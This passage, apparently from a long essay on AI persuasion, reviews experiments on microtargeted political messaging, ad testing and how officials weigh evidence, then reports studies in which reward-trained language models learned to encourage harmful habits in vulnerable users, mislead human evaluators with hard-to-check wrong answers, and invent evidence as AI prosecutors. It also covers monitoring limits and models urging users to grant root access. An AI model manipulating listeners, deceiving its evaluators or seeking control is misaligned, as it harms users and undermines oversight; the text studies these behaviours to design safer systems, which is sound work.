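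In a second sample, the broad message raised support for net zero policies from 42 to 52 percent. The individual messages did better than the broad one only among people who already favored climate action. Perfect tailoring can never do worse than the best single message, so the model's predictions of what people would respond to were probably wrong for many of them. The broad message also contained popular policies, such as tax incentives, so part of its success may come from those policies. An advocate for a bill that is already written can't swap its clauses for more popular ones.

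Messages that the model predicted people would dislike lowered support more than messages it predicted they would like raised it. Sorace and colleagues conclude that such targeting is more useful for turning people against something than for winning their support. An opponent of the safety bill could show each person only the clause they would hate. This would mislead by omission, even though every word might be true, and the opponent would be using personal profiles in a way that an honest advocate of the bill would not.

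Ads meant to discourage voting may be another case. On Wisconsin reports that a team led by Young Mie Kim recruited more than 10,000 Americans to install an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. People who saw such ads on Facebook were 1.9 percent less likely to vote than people who didn't. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote.

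*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of digital campaigns focus on average effects and can miss what happens in the targeted groups. $V$, the value of tailoring, is also an average and has the same limitation. If the right message would move 2 percent of people by 20 additional points and nobody else, $V$ would be only 0.4 points, but a manipulator looking for those few people would still find a profile very useful.

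In real campaigns, effects are often small with or without targeting. Aggarwal et al. (2023) conclude from a field experiment that even large digital campaigns in presidential elections probably have only modest effects on which groups turn out to vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017) analyzed 49 field experiments and found minimal persuasive effects in general elections, but they also describe some successes. In one, a pro-choice organization working with Todd Rogers and David Nickerson used a survey to find pro-choice voters before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, then told them by mail that the incumbent was pro-life. This changed how some of them voted. The organization needed to know only one opinion, which these voters had stated themselves, and it told them a true fact relevant to that opinion.

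### Testing messages instead of understanding people

A campaign can also improve its general message by testing several and keeping the best. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied how much this helps by analyzing 146 experiments that American campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads, all supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans, and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched a campaign ad or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had every experiment of this kind in Swayable's archive, so campaigns couldn't leave out their failures.

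| Elections | Average effect of an ad on vote choice | Standard deviation of the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column shows how much the ads' effects differed after the researchers removed the variation expected from chance. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 figure in the article's text from 1.5 to 1.4.) The standard deviation is about half the average effect. If ad effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten ads will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or nearly 80 percent more persuasive than a typical ad. A real test with a few hundred viewers per ad would capture less of this gain because it would sometimes pick the wrong ad.

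Theories of persuasion were a poor substitute for testing. Research assistants coded each ad for features that scholars and campaign staff consider important, including its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it offered facts, but hardly any feature consistently predicted success. The one exception was pushiness. Pushier ads did more to improve opinions of the candidates in both sets of 2020 races, but had no such consistent effect on vote choice. Facts didn't reliably make ads more persuasive, whereas they did help in the British study's long AI conversations, perhaps because an ad has room for so few.

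A test result is a kind of listener model. It predicts how an audience will respond to a message, as a causal listener model predicts how one person will respond, but it contains no information about why. A persuader can therefore do well at scale without representing anyone's beliefs or fears. This counts against the strong claim, but it isn't reassuring, because a campaign that tests only for votes will keep a misleading ad as readily as an honest one.

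Testing also favors whoever can reach the most people. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that buy television ads at $200 per vote, an estimate from earlier research. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more with it. Given the observed variation between ads, spending 10 to 13 percent of the budget on tests was worthwhile.

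These simulations assume that differences between ads shrink in proportion when the ads run outside the survey, which nobody had tested. According to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, survey effects are about 100 times field effects, so an average effect of 1.5 points in a survey becomes about 0.015 in the field, or 150 people in a million. An advocate that expected its survey results to hold among the public would badly overestimate its influence.

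### How officials respond to evidence

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they offered mayors the results of policy evaluations. The mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. The mayors valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

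In the other experiment, the researchers told mayors about research on a simple, effective policy, sending reminder letters to taxpayers. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. That effect on what governments did is much larger than a typical campaign ad's effect on survey answers. Hjort and colleagues suggest that governments may fail to adopt some effective policies because their leaders lack information. If so, an honest advocate can achieve a good deal just by informing them.

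Reminder letters are an easy case, though, because they are simple and mayors have an obvious interest in collecting taxes. The safety bill would impose costs on companies that may employ a legislator's constituents, and the evidence for it is less settled. Even with the letters, the information did not lead most mayors to change their policy. Some may already have been sending reminders, and others may have had reasons that no study would address.

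Officials can also misread evidence. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare policymakers with researchers and with practitioners, such as the staff of international organizations. Before seeing any results, the policymakers were more optimistic about development programs than the other two groups and more certain of their predictions, although they said they knew the programs less well. When participants saw evaluation results, they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. Vivalt writes in *Variance neglect* that she and Coville had set out to test for these two biases.

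An invented example shows how much the neglect of uncertainty could matter. Suppose a legislator thinks outside testing prevents about 10 percent of serious accidents, give or take 5 percentage points. A new study puts the figure at 30 percent. If the study's margin is also 5 points, she should settle halfway between the two, at 20 percent. If its margin is 20 points, she should move only to

$$\frac{10/5^2+30/20^2}{1/5^2+1/20^2}\approx 11\text{ percent}.$$

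If she ignores the margins, she might move to 20 percent in both cases. A dishonest advocate could exploit this by showing her the smallest and noisiest study with a spectacular result, while an honest one can use the same knowledge to tell her plainly that the noisy study should hardly change her mind. As with framing effects, neither advocate needs to know anything about this particular legislator.

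Vivalt and Coville's result is compatible with the Brazilian one, in which mayors valued larger studies. An official can prefer a large study when choosing what to read and still give too much weight to a small one that someone else, usually an advocate, provides.

### One official or a million voters

An advocate can have reason to research one official more thoroughly than any single voter. Suppose a bill is one vote short and only one legislator is undecided. Learning enough about her to make her 10 percentage points more likely to support the bill raises its chance of passing by the same amount. Learning as much about one voter would make almost no difference to an election. An advocate can therefore reasonably spend days reading about one legislator, and if the advocate is an AI, that research may cost little money.

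It would mostly need to learn about her position. An advocate could predict her likely objections better from her past votes, her speeches, the employers in her district and the advisers she trusts than from her age or temper. Much of this information is public, and lobbyists already use it. If a donor rather than an argument is holding her back, a persuader determined to win her vote would have to look for a way to pressure her or strike a bargain. A deep model of her would be most useful to an advocate willing to go beyond argument.

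Her advisers also limit what a manipulator can do. Suppose she will support the bill only if the case convinces her and two advisers, who each judge it independently. An appeal to her particular fears convinces her with probability 0.7 but each adviser with probability only 0.2. A well-documented argument convinces each of the three with probability 0.5. The appeal to fear then succeeds with probability $0.7\times0.2^2=0.028$, and the argument with probability $0.5^3=0.125$. If she decides alone after a private conversation, the appeal to fear is more likely to succeed, with probability 0.7 compared with 0.5 for the argument. So an AI has much less reason to study an official's weak points if she discusses the case with her staff before acting, although advisers who share her biases would protect her less.

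Neither experiment with officials compared a tailored briefing with the best general one, so they don't measure how much a deeper model would add. The mayors' response to the reminder letters shows that general information can change policy. It doesn't show whether detailed knowledge of one official would change policy more often, and the answer may differ between a simple tax policy and a disputed bill.

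### From experiments to real audiences

None of these experiments dealt with AI risk. Hewitt and colleagues found that what worked in one election often failed in the next, so an advocate for the safety bill shouldn't assume that messages that worked for candidates, climate policy or tax reminders will work for AI testing. The advocate could write several accurate versions of its case and test them on a sample of voters. It can't do this with a committee of twelve, because that is too few people for a meaningful experiment and a failed message may lose a vote.

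Another limit on the most impressive results with AI persuaders is that people outside a study can leave whenever they like. In the British experiments, conversations moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message, so they change more opinion in total only if the number of people who complete them is more than 66 to 71 percent of the number who would read the message. If half of the people who see the advocate's link would read 200 words but only one in twenty would talk for nine minutes, the short message would change about seven times as much opinion in total.

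The people who keep talking may also be unusual. The engineer might talk for an hour because he enjoys arguing about thresholds, while the parent closes the window after one reply. The legislator may never open it and instead ask an assistant for a one-page summary. The advocate would have to write that summary without knowing what the legislator or the assistant would have asked.

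## What a system learns when it is rewarded for changing minds

If an AI advocate loses readers after one reply, its developers can train it on the conversations that worked. This gives people who hold the strong claim their best answer to the experiments. They can accept that a long list of facts persuades people without any profile, and that o3 won its games while asking almost nothing, and still argue that a system rewarded for changing minds will learn to model its listeners because doing so earns a higher reward.

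### How reward can produce a listener model

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries different outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a simulated parent writes that she lies awake worrying about her daughter's chatbot. The advocate tries three replies. A summary of test results raises her support for the safety bill by 2 points, a question about her worries by 5, and a frightening story by 11. The average is 6. In a common form of the method, training changes the probability of each reply roughly in proportion to

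$$r_i-\bar r,$$

its own score minus the average, so here by −4, −1 and +5. The frightening story becomes more likely after messages like hers. If a calm engineer writes instead, the story might score 1 and the test results 9, and training would push the other way.

After thousands of such adjustments, the advocate's replies depend on whether a message sounds anxious. The advocate now has an implicit listener model, though nobody labeled the anxious parents or told it what anxiety is.

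The calculation rewards presenting a relevant fact and exploiting a weak point alike. If the engineer drops his objection after reading the clause that lets the regulator revise the threshold, training reinforces mentioning the clause. If the parent signs a petition because she is scared, training reinforces scaring her. A score taken at the end of the conversation doesn't capture the difference, which appears only later, when the engineer reads the rest of the bill and still supports it, while the parent calms down and regrets signing.

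Modeling individuals also brings no extra reward if the same reply works best on everyone, so the system can learn to give everyone that reply.

### Finding the few who give way

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce a model that distinguishes between users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist to people struggling with gambling, smoking, theft and similar problems. Most of the simulated users rated good advice highly. A minority, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings when the therapist encouraged the habit. The notes on each user included character traits, which suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

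When only 2 percent of users could be manipulated, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved properly with the rest. In the same therapy setting, it told one pharmacist that her plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets was clever.

A short calculation shows why selective harm earns the most reward. Suppose that encouragement scores one point more than good advice with a gameable user and one point less with anyone else. It then pays only if the user is more than 50 percent likely to be gameable. With no information, that probability is 2 percent, so encouraging everyone would lose points. Now suppose that a cue appears in the notes of 90 percent of gameable users and 1 percent of the others. Given the cue, the probability is

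$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.01}\approx0.65,$$

and encouragement pays. A system that reads the cue gains less than a hundredth of a point per user on average, which a human campaign would hardly notice.

The training method may have amplified that small gain. In most runs, Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations for each type of problem and reinforced the ten with the highest ratings. About three of the 160 would involve gameable users, and if those conversations got the highest ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the ones reinforced.

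In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the cues. These experiments show how little the model had to understand:

- When the only difference in the notes was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for others, the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible.
- When there were no notes and the users' messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell them apart in a single reply, but had no trouble over two.
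- When all users opened with identical messages, the model had to identify them from what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with others.

Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to manipulate, so a theory of human weakness would not have helped the model. It learned an association between a cue and a reward, which is much less than a causal model of the listener. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed the model down by making it more careful at first, in which case its existing knowledge about vulnerable people briefly protected them.

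The experiment with identical openings comes closest to testing whether a model learns about a person through conversation, but a model could do this by reacting to the user's second message, without planning a question to elicit it.

The researchers wrote the gameable users' preferences into the simulation, which guaranteed that targeting those users would be rewarded. The results show that models learn to exploit such an opportunity when it exists, but not how often real users provide one. They also show that the behavior is hard to detect. The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

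### Learning what evaluators overlook

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the models' outputs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train chatbots, and it usually rewards a model for output that a second program predicts people will approve. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences about chatbot responses. They had observed that people evaluating programs usually ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

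They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to check each program. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, for problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
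| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but their wrong programs became harder to read, and more of those programs passed the tests evaluators wrote. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27 percent of the full set. The audit argument predicts this pattern, in which the remaining flaws are concentrated where the panel doesn't check.

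The models knew nothing about the individual evaluators, so anything they learned about people concerned what evaluators in general check. Part of the improvement was ordinary good writing. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Training made its arguments consistent, which also helps when an argument is correct, but here it removed a warning sign that evaluators had relied on.

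### Training a prosecutor

Neither of these studies rewarded persuasion directly. Cheng and You did, and their small model seems to have learned mostly general skills. Over three rounds, it moved the listener it had trained against by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, up from 0.21 before training. It moved Mistral-7B, which it had not trained against, by 1.67 points, up from 1.34. If training had mainly taught it the first listener's weak points, it should have improved more with that listener. Cheng and You also report that the trained model gave more information and stated its claims with better-calibrated confidence. But Mistral was easier to persuade to begin with, and language models may share weaknesses.

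In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) turned 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, dating from 1674 to 1913, into a game like Kamenica and Gentzkow's. (This is not the team that measured heart rates.) An AI prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade an AI juror to convict. Its reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

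Stubborn jurors started at 10 percent confidence in conviction. The smaller of the two main prosecutors raised that by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards, to 96 percent. But it also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per game to more than six. The paper's example of an invented claim comes from an 1804 case in which a man was accused of murder during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, and the victim had been warned about his white clothes. The claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

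Training against a juror who was harder to persuade led to more lies. The smaller prosecutor used false information in 73 percent of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one. The lying also carried over to games about selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the prosecutors had not been trained on.

Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 games to see which of 42 tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change her mind had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeals were also linked to larger changes. Training therefore increased the dishonest arguments even though honest ones could also earn reward. These correlations don't show how much each tactic contributed to the changes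 in belief.

The tactics may reflect what persuades AI jurors more than what persuades people. For example, the prosecutor learned to write "I urge you to update your belief", which might annoy a human juror. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared AI models' judgments of single arguments with records of whether those arguments had persuaded people, and found only slight agreement for every model it tested. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A persuader trained against such models may learn to invent impressive evidence without learning how well fear works on people.

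### Looking for a listener model inside the system

Researchers can't tell from behavior alone how deeply a trained system models its listeners, so they may want to look inside it. One tool is a *probe*, a small program that tries to predict something from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty code written by a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead evaluators. That probe was designed to detect wrong outputs, so its failure doesn't show whether those models represented their evaluators.

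Researchers looking for a listener model could start with the therapist, training a probe to predict whether a user is gameable from the therapist's internal activity after the user's message. Success wouldn't show that the therapist's training taught it to recognize such users, because a model that has read human text can already recognize a trusting person, or one who likes red. The researchers would also have to run the probe on the original model, then artificially change the activity the probe reads in both models. If making a blue-loving user look like a red-loving one caused the trained therapist, but not the original model, to encourage gambling, training would have connected existing knowledge about users to a new behavior.

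Reading a model's written reasoning is easier but less reliable. When Williams and colleagues asked the therapist model to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed that it was willing to deceive the user for that purpose. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutor would be more honest if it were better at recognizing claims it had made up. Persuasion training had made it worse at this, so some of its made-up claims were probably errors rather than deliberate lies. The researchers added training that made it almost perfect at recognizing them, but it still used about as many dishonest tactics as before.

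### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Wen and colleagues also used the same kind of training to reward correctness rather than agreement, checking the models' outputs against the true answers and the full sets of programming tests. Accuracy rose, and when the models were wrong, they misled people far less often. However, the question-answering model's explanations became unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure, so rewarding a system for being right doesn't teach it to help people see that it is right.

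Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure what the listener ends up believing. In one of their dialogues, a seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house. Another AI estimates the buyer's beliefs about five features of the house after each message, and the researchers compare these with the truth. They call the gap *belief misalignment*, and it matched human judgments of deception better than the other measures they tried. One of those measures was the size of the change in belief. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer starts out undecided (the numbers are invented):

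| What the seller writes | Buyer's belief in a garage | Change in belief | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a garage | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| There is a garage | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| There is no garage | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The lie and the truth change the listener's belief by the same amount, and a system trained to keep that change small would do best by saying nothing. The distance between the listener's belief and the truth differs across all three replies, so training a system to reduce it also discourages misleading by omission, at least about the listed features. Abdulhai and colleagues report that using reinforcement learning to discourage deception reduced it by 77.6 percent compared with other instruction-tuned models. Their listeners were also AI models, and someone had to list the true facts in advance. Developers of an AI advocate could list what the safety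 bill contains, but not whether it would prevent accidents.

Dishonest tactics can be punished without a full list of facts, but the penalty also limits how persuasive a system becomes. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each dishonest tactic, the two main prosecutors used such tactics about 55 percent less often. Their effect on the stubborn juror's belief grew by only about a quarter during training, whereas rewarding belief alone had raised it by three quarters for the smaller prosecutor and more than doubled it for the larger. Starting from honest examples by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved both results, but without the penalty this benefit faded as training went on. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the evidence, perhaps because pressure is easier to recognize in the text.

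Developers could also delay the score until the listener has had a chance to reconsider. Suppose the frightening story raises the parent's support by 11 points at once, but by only 1 point after she has slept on it and read the other side. The test results raise it by 2 points at first and 4 points later. Delaying the score would then reinforce the test results instead of the story. This works only if she sees the other side, since a lie she never checks might keep its full effect. The developers would also lose the scores of everyone who doesn't come back, who may be the people who felt manipulated.

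The system might still model its listeners under any of these rewards. For example, an advocate rewarded for the parent's considered opinion does better if it can predict what she will regret.

### Which sense of "requires" the evidence supports

Wei and colleagues' untrained prosecutors already moved the stubborn juror a long way, and Wen and colleagues' untrained models got people to accept many wrong answers, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that persuasion fails without a detailed model of the listener. These studies also don't test whether the best persuaders need such a model, because none compared a persuader trained with access to its listeners' reactions to an otherwise identical one trained without it.

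These results do support the third sense of "requires", which concerns what training tends to produce. One system rewarded for approval learned to single out vulnerable users, and another learned to hide errors where evaluators don't look, though nobody had asked for either behavior. The systems' understanding of people was still shallow, and only the therapist system clearly learned to tell one listener from another. The British reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations with real people, gained little from profiles, so training on real political conversations may do little to make a system model individuals. The effect should be stronger where people differ more in what persuades them and their messages reveal those differences, as in a therapist's conversations with people fighting an addiction.

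## Building a safe AI advocate under each view

The developers of an AI advocate choose what it learns from, what it finds out about its listeners and what it may tell them, and each view of persuasion suggests different choices. For the safety bill, someone who accepts the strong claim would build at most an evidence finder, which never talks to the public. Someone who thinks a rough picture of the audience is enough would build a file-based advocate, and someone who thinks it only matters how knowledge of the audience is used would build a supervised one.

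| | Evidence finder | File-based advocate | Supervised advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it receives** | AI models to test, the bill, published studies | The bill, a public file of evidence, the listener's questions | The bill, all published evidence, everything the listener writes |
| **What it may write** | Test reports that outsiders can reproduce | Answers that cite items in the file | Any accurate argument that avoids a list of banned methods |
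| **What the developers log** | Every test, including those that found nothing | The items it cited and the version of the file | Whole conversations and a follow-up a week later |

### Leaving the persuasion to people

If persuading people requires the same model of them as deceiving them does, the safest choice is not to build an AI advocate. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that people can already make any good argument themselves. The campaign for the bill would then have no AI advocate, while opponents who don't share the worry could build one.

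The evidence finder is a compromise. It looks for faults in released AI models and records how to reproduce each one. A member of the campaign takes the report to the legislator, whose staff can repeat the steps. Since the evidence finder never talks to the people the campaign wants to persuade, its training does little to reward modeling them. Christiano's hope that aligned systems could demonstrate the risks of unaligned ones is similar.

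How much is lost depends on the size of the audience. Five campaign workers can visit a committee of twelve in a few days. But 100 volunteers holding ten conversations a day each would need 1,000 days to reach a million voters, and they would probably persuade fewer of them than an AI would, since even elite debaters moved opinion less.

The evidence finder can still learn to please the people it works for. If its developers reward it for reports that impress the campaign, they recreate the problem of the auditors with a blind spot. They could instead reward it only when an independent laboratory reproduces the fault, but that wouldn't show whether the fault matters or whether the bill would have caught it. The campaign can also mislead people with accurate reports. If the system tests 40 models and finds serious faults in four, a speaker can describe those four and omit the other 36. Outsiders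 can notice the omission by checking the log of every test.

OpenAI already requires a similar division of labor. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* let campaigns use its models to summarize research or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. They forbid campaign chatbots that talk to the public, as well as messages for particular individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each message first. The rules define campaigning as advocacy about candidates, parties and ballot measures, which doesn't include advocacy about a bill before a legislature. But OpenAI also forbids lobbying, which probably covers an AI that argues for the bill to a legislator. OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, which is different from the strong claim. A strict holder of the strong claim would allow only the test reports, because a system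 that helps with speeches needs at least an audience-level model.

### Working from a public file of evidence

Someone who thinks an AI can persuade people with evidence, without knowing much about them, can let it talk to voters as long as it relies on the evidence. The developers collect studies, test reports and cost estimates in a public file, and let the bill's opponents add to it. They tell the advocate to inform people rather than persuade them. When the software engineer asks whether the bill's threshold will go out of date, the advocate cites the clause that lets the regulator revise it. When the legislator asks what the bill would cost a company in her district and the file contains no estimate, the advocate has to tell her so.

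The restrictions may reduce persuasive power only slightly. Profiles added less than half a point in the British study, and an AI that only informed conspiracy believers did about as well as one that tried to persuade them. Giving up rewards for persuasion would reduce it more, at least with a small open-weight model, which gained about 3 points from the persuasion reward model.

Such rewards are also hard to avoid. The advocate's developers usually start from a model that another company has already trained on people's approval. They may then reward persuasion without noticing, for example by keeping whichever version of the advocate's instructions wins the most signatures. They could instead keep the version whose listeners score best on a quiz about the bill.

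OpenAI (2025) similarly distinguishes general from targeted persuasion in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A model may write a persuasive political speech for a broad audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is leaning toward a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests and the general case for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored message for someone else by pretending to be that person.

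That line is thin, because the father's daughters affect which information the model offers him, and choosing information to suit a listener is a large part of tailoring. Models may also fail to follow the rule reliably. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their developers' own written rules, mainly by having each model judge its own answers. GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

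The file-based advocate can still fail if its file is accurate but one-sided. Opponents may refuse to contribute, or may add so many weak studies that nobody can find the good ones. Listeners also reveal things the developers never asked for. Suppose the parent writes that she hasn't slept for three nights and asks whether the bill covers chatbots at school. A second program could pass on only the question, so that the advocate can't exploit her state. But the advocate would then answer her as though nothing were wrong, which is safer but not kind, and it might miss that she needs a different sort of help.

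### Controlling how the advocate uses what it knows

If all that matters is how the advocate uses its knowledge, it can read everything the parent writes. Its developers give it the aim of leaving her with the opinion she would hold after seeing all the evidence, and they forbid methods such as guilt, false urgency and stoking fear. Once she mentions the sleepless nights, it may tell her how rare serious accidents are or suggest that she decide another day, but it must not keep returning to the subject until she signs.

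This design relies heavily on supervision, which costs money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. An advocate also needs human reviewers, and rare misconduct is hard to find by reading conversations at random. Suppose the advocate manipulates one listener in a thousand. Reviewers who read 500 random conversations will come across a case with probability

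$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39,$$

and they still have to recognize it. They would need to read about 3,000 to raise the probability to 95 percent. In a million conversations, meanwhile, the advocate would manipulate about 1,000 people. The therapist model that singled out 2 percent of its users suggests a better method, which is to have testers pose as anxious, lonely or gullible listeners.

The logs are also a danger because they contain the parent's fears in her own words. A thief or a new owner of the campaign would get the personal profiles that the file-based advocate's developers never collect. Deleting each conversation after the follow-up would reduce this risk but leave less evidence for anyone who later suspects the advocate.

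### Testing for manipulation

Reviewers need to know what to look for and whether it matters. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's attempts to manipulate people from the effects on what those people believe and do. They consider an attempt harmful in itself because it interferes with a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails.

The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment in a safe or a risky fund, or a choice between two invented dietary supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent information. The rest read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could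 act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on other groups. They had first compared its judgments with those of people. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of responses when the model being tested was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't, so an instruction not to deceive doesn't keep a model from frightening people. If tactics appeared independently in each response, the chance of at least one in a five-response conversation would be $1-0.912^5$, or about 37 percent, even without instructions to manipulate. The real figure is probably lower, since a model that uses a tactic once may well repeat it with the same person.

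The table compares both versions of the AI with the information cards. "No clear difference" means that chance could explain the results.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants held a view more strongly** | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | The version not told to manipulate did worse than the cards |
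| **Participants switched sides** | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The version told to manipulate did best |
| **They signed a petition or asked for further advice** | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| **They committed bonus money** | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

In the policy conversations, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of responses with a manipulative tactic but had no detectable additional effect on participants. This is encouraging for the supervised advocate, because a ban on such tactics may barely reduce its persuasiveness. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them when someone was already resisting. Attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings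 were associated with more change. These correlations are weak evidence, since the researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

Leaving out facts isn't one of the test's eight tactics, so an advocate for the safety bill could get a perfect score while hiding the clause on open-weight models from the engineer. Both versions of Gemini also argued for one side and concealed their goal. A better test would list facts that could change a listener's mind, count how many the advocate left out, and include a version of the advocate that announces its aim. The developers would have to repeat the test in each country where they used the advocate, because the results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

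They should also check whether the advocate would argue for something harmful. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models attempt this, regardless of whether they succeed. The test, from the research organization FAR.AI, covers 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts to violent crimes. The model argues with a simulated user, and another model judges whether each message tries to persuade. Simulating the user avoids exposing real people to arguments for terrorism, and measuring attempts catches those that might fail with most people but work on a few.

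Every model argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini tried to talk a user into attacking strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30 percent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers can change this behavior quickly. After Kowal and colleagues reported their results to Google, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme positions than earlier versions.

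One of the six categories is attempts to escape control, such as telling the user to give the model root access (full control of a computer). The advocate's developers could run this part of the test on the advocate. A refusal would be some evidence about how it uses its abilities, but wouldn't reassure someone who holds the strong claim, because a system that refuses to manipulate its operators may still be able to.

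### What a truth constraint leaves out

Both advocates that talk to people have a truth constraint. Instructing an AI to be accurate more than halved its success at promoting conspiracy theories, but belief in them still rose, partly because an AI can mislead by leaving out facts.

One remedy is to require the advocate to state the strongest evidence against its position. This would help the engineer, as long as the bill's opponents choose the evidence. They would tell him about the clause on open-weight models, whereas the advocate might pick an objection it can easily answer.

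The remedy works less well when the evidence is a large collection of mixed results. Take again the 50 comparisons of testing methods, each of which raises or lowers the engineer's odds by a factor of 1.5. Suppose the advocate shows him five favorable results and the strongest unfavorable one. If he takes these six as all there is, he multiplies his odds by

$$1.5^{5-1}\approx 5.$$

The advocate can do this whether the full set contains 30 favorable results or only 20, so a true claim and a false one look equally good to the listener. If the advocate also has to report the totals, the listener can tell the two cases apart. The rule should therefore require the totals as well as the best counterexample.

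Announcing the persuasive aim gives the engineer a reason to ask for that count. The announcement made little measurable difference to how well the AI persuaded conspiracy believers, so an honest advocate may lose little by making it. But knowing the aim isn't enough, since the judge in the economists' example knew what the prosecutor wanted and still decided no more cases correctly. A useful announcement would therefore also explain what the listener can do, such as ask for the opponents' best arguments or the number of studies on each side. The advocate should repeat it before asking for a signature, because the parent may have forgotten it.

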